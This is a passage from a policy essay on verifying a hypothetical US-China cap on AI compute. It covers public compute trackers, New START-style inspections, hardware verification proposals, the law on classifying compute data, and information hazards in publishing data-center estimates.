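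Finding a site in the first place is harder, because analysts usually need a news story or a permit to start from. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. A government that wanted to hide a site would keep it out of the news and the permit database, so the other side would also need its own satellites and informants.

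Trackers can do almost nothing to help distinguish permitted use from forbidden use. Suppose an agreement let companies serve customers but banned training runs above a certain size. The same chips can do both, and photographs can't show which one they are doing. The federation notes that cars outside an operating data center show only that staff are probably there. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*. States want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. The parties could avoid the problem by capping the size of campuses, which outsiders can check, but that would also limit ordinary services.

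### Enough transparency, but not too much

Two rivals that both arm often end up about where they started, only poorer. They could agree to stop and let inspectors in to ease fears of cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors would see other things too. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

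Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. In each short period, a secret effort has some chance of success. If it succeeds, everyone finds out at once. If it doesn't, the other state may still detect it. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the first state will comply if

[success + detection × (1 − success)] × reward ≥ success × gain − cost

"Success" is the chance that the secret effort works in one period, and "detection" is the chance of catching it if it doesn't. The reward is what the state would lose if the deal collapsed, and the gain is what it would win by becoming armed. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, the gain is 10, the cost of trying is 0.2 and the reward is 2. The state will then comply if the chance of detection is at least 33%. If the gain were 20, detection would have to reach 89%. (The numbers are invented.)

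If satellites and spies can reach that level on their own, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to open up, which may not be safe. If opening up did not weaken it militarily, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. When inspections reveal useful secrets, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both sides.

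Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence of weapons programs didn't reassure them. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War arms agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

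Data centers hold many secrets besides how many chips they have. Some store the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Others store customers' data or are used for military work. A close inspection could also help a saboteur far more than a list of addresses would.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press and privately owned sites, because outsiders already know so much about it. Public tracking might therefore make inspections slightly easier for the United States to accept, since less is left to reveal. But that advantage doesn't extend to model weights, and American companies have many of the most valuable ones. China publishes less about itself, so it could lose more from inspectors looking around.

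The model also assumes that the watching state sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent party, which compute trackers can easily do by mistake.

### A cap of 2 million H100e

Suppose two countries agree that neither will hold more than 2 million H100e, and one of them secretly holds 2.6 million. Suppose also that a public tracker's estimates run from 0.66 to 1.5 times the true figure, a slightly narrower range than ChinaTalk's for China. The tracker could then report anything from 1.7 to 3.9 million.

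The other country sees only the report and has to work backwards. A report of 2.6 million could come from a true total as low as 1.7 million, which would be legal. To prove a breach, the report has to be above

2 million × 1.5 = 3 million

| True holding | Lowest report | Highest report | Would the report prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 1.3 million | 2.9 million | No, and there isn't one |
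| 2.6 million | 1.7 million | 3.9 million | Only if it is above 3 million |
| 4.6 million | 3.04 million | 6.9 million | Yes, always |

If every figure in the range were equally likely, the tracker would prove this breach about 41% of the time. A country would have to hold more than 4.5 million H100e, over twice the cap, before the tracker was certain to prove a breach. The other side could accept weaker evidence and treat any report above 2 million as a violation. It would then catch the cheater 87% of the time, but would also accuse an honest country with 1.9 million about 53% of the time. If the penalty for cheating is that both sides go back to racing, false accusations at that rate would soon end the agreement.

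Adding up many sites can improve the estimate, though less than it would if the errors at each site were independent. Epoch AI thinks its figure for a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If a country had ten equal sites with independent errors, the total would be within about 11% of the truth, also about 80% of the time, which would usually be good enough to expose a holding of 2.6 million. But an analyst who is wrong about which chips a company is installing will be wrong at all of its sites, and the total leaves out any sites that nobody has found.

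A tracker is more likely to detect the cheating if the cheater puts its extra chips in one place. The extra 600,000 H100e would need about 500 MW of IT power at the density Epoch AI estimates for Abilene and Colossus 2 (roughly 1,200 H100e per megawatt), and nearly 1,300 MW at the density it estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger. A tracker would probably notice an undeclared campus of a gigawatt or more during construction, and a rival's satellites almost certainly would. Hiding compute is therefore harder for a country with less efficient chips.

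A careful cheater would spread the chips across several sites. With Nvidia's newer chips, six sites of just under 100 MW each could hold all 600,000, and Epoch AI says it often misses sites of that size. This would cost more and might not suit a single huge training run, but it would still break the cap.

### Declared sites and the example of New START

Verifying an agreement is easier if the parties have to declare their sites. An undeclared gigawatt campus is then a violation, however many chips it holds. Outsiders can check whether a large building is on a list much more reliably than they can tell whether a party's chip total is 2.0 or 2.6 million.

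New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Twice a year the two governments exchanged detailed data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, including their locations. They also notified each other of changes, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The public saw little more than totals. In the last full exchange, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. No compute tracker could count a country's chips precisely enough to show compliance by so small a margin.

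Governments could exchange compute data in the same way. Each would give the other a confidential list of its sites, with the number and type of chips at each. Inspectors would visit a few sites at random, and the public would get national totals. Confidential lists can include details that companies would not want competitors to read. The two governments can also discuss a suspicious building privately before either commits to an accusation, whereas a public tracker's report might force an angry reply within a day. But legislators and other countries have to trust what the two governments tell them, and both governments might prefer to overlook a violation.

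The exchange also lasts only as long as both sides want it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States then stopped sending its own data. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without an agreed replacement.

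After the suspension, American agencies had to rely on their own monitoring. The State Department judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but not by a large amount. As in the compute example, outsiders could rule out a huge breach but not a modest one. Public tracking doesn't need the other government's permission, so it would continue after a suspension. It couldn't replace the lists and inspections, but it would give people outside government some idea of whether a build-up had started.

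### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Under New START, a country could cover the warheads on a missile before inspectors arrived, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. Several proposals for AI similarly try to let an inspector learn whether a company followed a rule, but little else.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) has one of the most detailed designs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, which is a short code calculated from the weights that can't be used to reconstruct them. The owner would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner to show that a permitted run had produced them. A computer that both sides trusted could repeat parts of the training, so the inspectors wouldn't have to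 see the model.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If a forbidden run used a share *s* of a country's chips, the chance of missing it with *n* random checks is

(1 − *s*)^*n*

If a country with 2 million chips used 50,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 120 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was involved. If the run used only 5,000 chips, they would need to check about 1,200. These figures hold only if every chip is on the list from which the inspectors choose. Shavit therefore also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Satellite tracking would be a useful second check, because it can be used to look for sites that might hold unlisted chips.

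Another approach is to restrict how chips connect to each other. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes chips that can exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group. This would hinder large training runs, which need thousands of chips working closely together, more than serving customers, which needs relatively few. Inspectors could check the connections without examining the data passing through them. However, developers may find ways to train with slower connections, which they have a strong incentive to do even without this restriction.

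Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine several verification methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. They think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but caution that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Each side would also have to trust equipment inside its rival's data centers, and China has little reason to trust a security feature designed by an American company. An agreement signed in the next year or two would probably have to rely on lists, site visits and satellite images.

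### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

After President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their teams had already discussed AI during trade talks that month.

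*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, counts a September meeting led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the first round of US-China AI talks, and says the two sides scheduled the next round for November 27. It isn't clear whether that round took place. On November 10, Bessent had listed its likely subjects as incident alerts, good practice in testing advanced models before release, and ways to keep humans in control of them (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

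Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compute data wouldn't help with monitoring, since a count of chips can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

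Neither government has publicly named compute data as a subject for the dialogue. They do discuss chips, but as goods one side wants to restrict and the other wants to buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes.

A cap on compute also seems far from what either leader wants. Trump said that he and Xi both favored "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead". Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problems of verifying it matter much. Chris McGuire, who used public chip estimates to argue against selling H200s to China, thinks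 the September results may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

Some people in the AI industry also support slowing down. Employees of AI companies have called for a coordinated slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control of superintelligence. But a letter or an essay can't settle how one company or country would check on another.

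The incident channel could still help prepare for a compute agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A compute agreement would also need to protect sensitive information, and it would need domestic reporting rules because the US government can't give China an accurate list of American chips until American companies have reported theirs.

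## When can governments classify compute data, and when should they?

If American companies had to report their chips, officials would have to decide who else could read the reports. The strictest option is to classify them, which means formally restricting access because their release would damage national security. A president can easily classify a government file, but not a spreadsheet that Epoch AI compiled from photographs and permits.

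### What American officials may classify

Obama (2009) set four conditions for classification in *Executive Order 13526*, and no later president appears to have changed them. An authorized official has to make the decision. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must concern one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of important infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage its release could cause. An official with significant doubts may not classify it.

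Epoch AI's estimates don't meet the ownership condition for classification because Epoch AI produced them itself from publicly available material. If an estimate matches a figure in a classified file, the estimate stays public, but the file remains classified and officials who have read it can't confirm the match.

A tracker that works for the government has less freedom to publish. If the Pentagon commissions a study of Chinese data centers, the study counts as produced for the government. Contractors and grantees who think something they wrote needs classifying must also protect it while an agency decides, which can take 30 days. A tracker that wants to publish everything should therefore be careful about taking government money.

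Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if it reveals something that the separate facts don't, a rule that reflects the mosaic effect. The collection must still meet the other conditions, so the Commerce Department could classify its own list of every large American cluster, but not Epoch AI's.

Officials may not classify information to conceal inefficiency, spare an organization embarrassment or restrain competition. Hiding one American company's chip count from another to slow the race between them would look a lot like restraining competition. Officials also couldn't lawfully hide smuggling figures just because the figures made export controls look bad. These bans are hard to enforce, though, because officials can usually claim they had a lawful reason.

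### The Progressive case and other exceptions

Congress made a large exception for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on designing, making or using them, or on making the nuclear material they need, are secret unless the government declassifies them. This applies no matter who came up with the data, so lawyers call them "born secret".

In 1979 the government sued under this law to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist without a security clearance who had worked out roughly how the bomb works by reading public sources, touring weapons plants and asking questions. The government argued that the article contained secret data even if every source was public, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication.

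The government failed to keep the information secret. A researcher working for the defense found a secret weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

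Morland worked roughly as compute trackers do, by putting public facts together and drawing conclusions. The government delayed his article for about six months and made it famous. It would have a much weaker case against a tracker, because Congress has passed no comparable law on compute and a chip count doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Even with a new law, the government would have to persuade judges that the harm was serious enough to justify stopping publication. It failed to do that in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

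A less famous law from 1938 could apply to some data centers. The law makes it a crime to publish a photograph or map of a military installation that the president has designated as vital, unless the military gives permission. President Truman's 1950 designation includes commercial plants that make classified military equipment, and a president could perhaps add a cluster that trains models for the Pentagon. But prosecutors have seldom used the law, and a court might not apply it to a satellite picture that anyone can buy.

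Other laws protect narrower kinds of information. The Patent Office can issue a secrecy order forbidding inventors to disclose an invention if a defense agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, even if the inventors had no government funding. Several thousand of these orders are in force. An order could cover a new way of linking distant chips, but not the number of chips in a building.

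Companies can also tell the Department of Homeland Security about weak points in their infrastructure, and a 2002 law bars the department from releasing this information in response to public-records requests. Anyone who finds the same facts independently can still publish them. The federal regulator of the power grid similarly protects engineering details, but its rule doesn't cover information that gives only a facility's general location.

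### The missing pictures of the Middle East

The government has more influence over the satellite companies that supply trackers with pictures. American satellite companies need a license from the Commerce Department, which can order them to stop taking or selling certain pictures. The government appears never to have formally used this power, known as shutter control. During the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, it instead bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the country.

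The war with Iran in 2026 led to much wider restrictions. On March 10, ten days after the war began, Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). Its American competitor Vantor was also delaying or blocking images. Both companies said that no government had ordered this (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). However, both have federal contracts, which gave them a reason to please the US government.

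On April 4 Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Planet said the government wanted providers to do this "voluntarily", according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Planet applied the policy to images from March 9 onward and expected to keep it until the conflict ended. It called the new arrangement a "managed access model" (The Wire, 2026).

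Planet said it had introduced the earlier delay to keep adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies. A delay makes sense for images of troops or aircraft, which may move within hours. It makes less sense for data centers, because they don't move and a two-week delay would barely hinder anyone trying to track or attack them.

An indefinite hold is much more serious for people who check official claims. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes the restrictions as a problem for investigative reporters. Researchers comparing a Gulf company's building schedule with dated photographs, as the Federation of American Scientists did at Ajman, would presumably have faced the same problem.

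But Washington's request didn't bind the European Space Agency, whose images Bloomberg used to check Iran's claims about Bahrain. A similar request to withhold images of Texas or Virginia would probably be even less effective, because foreign companies could keep selling them and there would be no war to justify the request.

The United States has already tried a lasting limit of this kind. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available elsewhere. Regulators set the limit at two meters per pixel and relaxed it to 40 centimeters only in 2020, years after a European company had begun selling 50-centimeter images. During those years, the rule mostly sent customers to that company.

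### Reports that only the government reads

A government can require companies to report compute data in confidence without classifying it. The government promises not to release what a company reports, but the company can still publish the information and outsiders can still try to estimate it.

The United States came close to such a system in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out an order by President Biden (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Companies would have notified the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. They would also have reported plans for the next six months and answered any questions within 30 days. Biden's order also required companies to report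 the location and total computing power of these clusters.

The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and planned to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act. That law forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The department thought no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time.

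The cluster threshold would have covered some sites under 100 MW, which public trackers often miss. Measured in eight-bit operations, the threshold equals about 50,000 H100e, which would need around 41 MW of IT power at the density Epoch AI estimated for Abilene. But the rule counted only machines joined by fast networks, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by splitting up its chips.

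The threshold for training runs would have become outdated. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 but not its better successor, GPT-5. The proposed reports would have covered safety tests and security measures, so the government could have missed that information about GPT-5.

The rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed".

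Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers what AI models can do but not how much compute they used. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

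This secrecy meets the ownership condition, because the government runs the tests. There is also a good reason for it, since a detailed test of cyberattacks could teach someone how to carry them out. But the public can't see where the threshold is, and outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the director has applied it consistently.

### Europe's confidential reports

The European Union still uses training compute. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must also publish a list of such models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

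Officials have to keep business secrets in these notifications confidential, so the public may learn that a model is on the list but only the minimum compute its training could have used. GPT-5 and Grok 4 would both qualify, though Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute differ by a factor of about eight. Publishing only the list seems a reasonable compromise, because the public learns which developers have extra duties and competitors don't learn how efficiently a model was trained.

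It isn't clear whether the European Commission has published the list of AI models with systemic risk. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) doesn't mention it, though it does announce a list of more than 180 organizations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. On August 29 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security. The Commission hasn't publicly named the developers that received those, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

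The EU's rules for data centers show how confidentiality can go too far. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report energy use, water use and other figures to an EU database, according to the law firm DLA Piper. But the European Commission and member states must keep each site's figures confidential, and the public gets only national totals.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this clause to nearly identical proposals from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission's first draft had said only that it would publish totals. Microsoft and DigitalEurope also wanted to prevent people from getting the figures through freedom of information requests. But both asked for other changes that they didn't get, as the barristers at Landmark Chambers point out.

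The clause's justification is commercial, not security-related. An American official couldn't classify the same figures on commercial grounds. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, including a treaty on access to environmental information. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to scrap the clause.

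The Commission privately feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures, according to Schmidt and Joyner's sources. Even without publication, only about 770 sites had reported, or 36% of those that should have, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Perhaps even fewer would have reported to a public database, but residents could at least have checked whether a nearby data center had reported and complained if it hadn't.

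### China and Britain

Chinese officials have much broader powers than American ones. China's state-secrets law covers economic, scientific and technological matters that affect national security or interests, and it doesn't require the state to own the information first. A revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests. A researcher in China who published something like Epoch AI's database would run a serious risk and might not know in advance which figures were forbidden.

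Even so, these laws didn't keep Huawei's site at Horinger secret. The site was visible in satellite images, Epoch AI's analysts were beyond the reach of Chinese police, and a local government had posted a notice about the next building. The laws probably do more to stop Chinese citizens from checking their own government's claims than to stop foreigners from counting chillers in satellite images.

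Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside services such as energy and water. This gives operators more government help in an emergency, but it doesn't make their addresses secret. Developers still file public planning applications. The government's cyber security bill, introduced in November 2025, would require larger data centers to report serious incidents to a regulator.

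### How the United States disclosed its warheads

The number of American nuclear warheads is a useful precedent because the government has both hidden and published it. In 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs, and officials didn't want Moscow to find out how few it had. They kept the total secret long after that reason had disappeared. Officials later worried that someone who knew both the number of warheads and the total amount of nuclear material could work out how much each warhead needed.

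In 1994 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the totals of US nuclear warheads for 1945 to 1961 as part of a campaign to regain public trust after decades of secrecy. The Obama administration published the rest in May 2010, during a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had 5,113 warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The Pentagon said openness would help efforts to stop proliferation and negotiate further cuts.

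Under President Trump, the government published the number of warheads in the US nuclear stockpile for 2017, but in 2019 it refused to release the next figure, without giving a reason. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, again citing nonproliferation. It then released nothing new until July 2024, when it gave a total of 3,748 warheads.

The American publication of its warhead total in 2010 seems to have done no obvious harm, but it didn't achieve much. Britain announced its own total a few weeks later, then became more secretive again in 2021. Russia and China didn't publish theirs. Experts also learned little from the American number, because the Federation of American Scientists had already estimated 5,100 warheads, only 13 too few. A rival with its own intelligence services had presumably come close too.

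The comparison with compute is imperfect because the government owned every warhead and could count them, but it doesn't own most AI chips and has no exact count. The secrecy is also nearly reversed. The United States published its total number of warheads but kept their designs and many details of where it stored them secret, while for AI the addresses of the largest sites are public and the national total is only an estimate. An official compute total based on confidential company reports would give the public new information without revealing anything about a particular site.

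### Which compute data would be worth classifying?

No American official appears to have publicly proposed classifying private trackers' estimates. Officials could classify some of the government's own compute data, but meeting the legal conditions isn't enough reason to do so. They should also consider whether a rival could get the data anyway, and who would lose the ability to check on the government or a company.

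Officials should also set an early end date for classification. If they can't choose an earlier date, the standard period is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. Even ten years is far too long for a chip count. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 grew by a third in under four months, so a secret figure for such a site would be badly out of date within a year or two.

#### Military clusters

An enemy who knew which clusters served the military would know which ones to attack. The NSA used a similar argument about its data center in Bluffdale, Utah. When a reporter for The Salt Lake Tribune asked the city how much water the site used, an NSA official objected that people could use the figure to work out the site's computing power. He was right in principle, since Epoch AI also starts from cooling when it estimates a data center's computing power. But Utah's records committee ordered the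 city to release the figures in 2014.

The Bluffdale site was already well known, and its size was visible from the road. A government can hide what a military cluster does, and may be able to hide a small one inside a commercial data center, but it can't hide a large building. It therefore makes sense to classify the users, the software and the work, but there is little point in hiding the address. Congressional committees can check the classified information, while residents still need figures on water and power.

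#### Security layouts

The case for secrecy is strongest for plans that show a site's fences, guard routines and vulnerable equipment, because they help an attacker far more than an address does and the public rarely needs them. The government can't classify a company's own plans just because they are sensitive. But if a government team inspects a site and writes a report on its weaknesses, the government owns the report and can classify it.

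Secrecy does make it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone has fixed the problems inspectors find. Officials could make checking easier by publishing how many sites they inspected and how many failed, without names or methods. Builders and equipment suppliers will still know parts of the layout, but secrecy could stop an attacker who doesn't have a source among them.

#### Estimates of rivals

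An exact American estimate of China's chips might reveal an intercepted message or an informant at Huawei, so agencies have good reason to classify the evidence and the details. But if they classify every estimate, voters and most legislators can't judge claims that China is catching up, and a false alarm like the missile gap could go unchallenged for longer.

Agencies can often publish a rough total without revealing how they got it. In its 2024 annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads. The Commerce Department has given Congress a public estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make. A published range for China's total compute, with the sources removed, would be similar. Outsiders could compare it with ChinaTalk's estimate, and a large difference would give Congress a reason to ask questions in private.

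#### A state-run training project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. It wanted the government to give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission didn't propose classifying compute data, but information produced under such contracts could meet the ownership condition for classification. The companies could then have to keep secret much of what trackers now follow, though trackers could still publish their own estimates.

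Supporters of secrecy could argue that China would copy the project's methods or speed up its own work if it knew how much progress the Americans were making. Copying is a real danger, and it would also be a reason to hide the size of an unexpectedly small training run. But secrecy could also lead China to speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can adjust their speed, a longer delay before rivals learn of each other's progress can make it impossible for them to hold back. Secrecy would also harm the public more here than in the other cases, because outsiders would have little means of checking the safety of what might be the world's most powerful AI.

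Such a project would be hard to hide, both because of its buildings and because the well-known researchers it needed would suddenly stop publishing. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported the British program, but Flyorov reached his conclusion without their reports. A government could reasonably classify the project's methods, model weights and recent results, but it would gain little by denying that the project existed or hiding its approximate size.

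## How can trackers publish with less harm?

Governments can rarely classify what a tracker works out from public sources, so trackers mostly decide for themselves what to hold back. Instead of withholding a finding entirely, a tracker can leave out a picture, round a number or wait six months, though each of these also makes the work less useful to honest readers.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The harm can come from an enemy, such as a saboteur with a map, or from a competitor who means no harm but learns how to train a model more cheaply. The definition excludes false information, so the inflated estimates of Soviet missiles wouldn't count, although they did a lot of damage.

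Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to an especially useful fact can add to the risk even if the fact was already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through a huge number of possibilities. Trackers will miss this hazard if they consider only whether readers could already have found the information. A ranking of the largest data centers is an example of such a hazard, though the risk it adds is probably small.

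Hiding information can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The least cautious tracker decides

Several trackers work from the same satellite images, permits and news reports. If four of them find something that would be harmful to publish and three withhold it, the fourth can still publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the benefits.

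In their model, each person judges the value of an action with some random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, then with *N* people

chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose publishing a detailed site plan would do more harm than good, and the net harm equals the standard error in each tracker's judgment. If the errors are normally distributed, a single tracker would publish the plan 16% of the time. With four trackers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

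Real trackers differ from this model in two ways, which have opposite effects. They read the same documents and each other's work, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% no matter how many trackers there were. But they can also gain attention or subscribers by publishing first, whereas the people in the model care only about the common good.

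Trackers who can't consult each other could set a higher threshold for publishing. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which actions are as likely to be good as bad. Two people should each act only if they estimate the net benefit at more than 0.54 standard errors. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard error.

Trackers could also agree on a common rule. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) mentions a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for possible misuse, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help make biological weapons. Unlike a journal, which can reject a paper, a tracker can't stop a blogger from posting a list. One blogger, Quirk, describes collecting the addresses and coordinates of data centers from five public sources.

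A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. They think it may be too soon to say whether one of their own examples, the publication of *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, was a mistake. The curse also applies only to information that is harmful on balance. Most capacity figures probably aren't, but a plan of a site's weak points could well be.

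### What Epoch AI hides and what it names

Epoch AI has treated Chinese sites in two very different ways. In the public version of its older dataset of GPU clusters (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip), it removed the names of clusters in China and Hong Kong, removed the links to its sources, and rounded the numbers to one significant figure. It kept the full data private but said it might give some trusted researchers access on request.

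Epoch said its caution was meant to protect its public sources and make owners less likely to remove information. It was responding to reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. In its explanation, Epoch didn't mention attacks or races. It isn't clear how necessary this caution was, since the paper behind the dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimates that Epoch's coverage of Chinese AI computing power stayed between 10 and 20% from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024.

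The newer database names Huawei's site at Horinger and gives its capacity building by building. Under the old rule, readers would have seen an unnamed Chinese cluster with about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have explained the difference publicly. The most likely reason is that it now relies on different evidence. At the newer database's launch, Epoch AI said the older one had relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports, while the new one used satellite images and permits to check capacity independently. Huawei can't hide cooling towers from satellites as easily as it can have a web page taken down. This is only a partial explanation, though, because the Horinger entry also quotes a local government announcement, the kind of source the old rule protected.

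Epoch doesn't appear to have published a policy on the physical security of the sites it maps. It has been more open about the risk that its work speeds up AI. In an online discussion, its staff said they were willing to publish some work that plausibly does, because they think reliable evidence leads to better decisions. One example they gave was FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models.

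Epoch has also described how it decides what to publish. Any employee can object to a planned publication, and Epoch drops it if the staff conclude that the harm outweighs the benefit. If they can't agree, they consult trusted partners. Epoch shares some of the work it holds back privately with selected people. This is a sensible precaution against the unilateralist's curse, but it applies only to Epoch's own publications.

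### Six ways to publish less about Horinger

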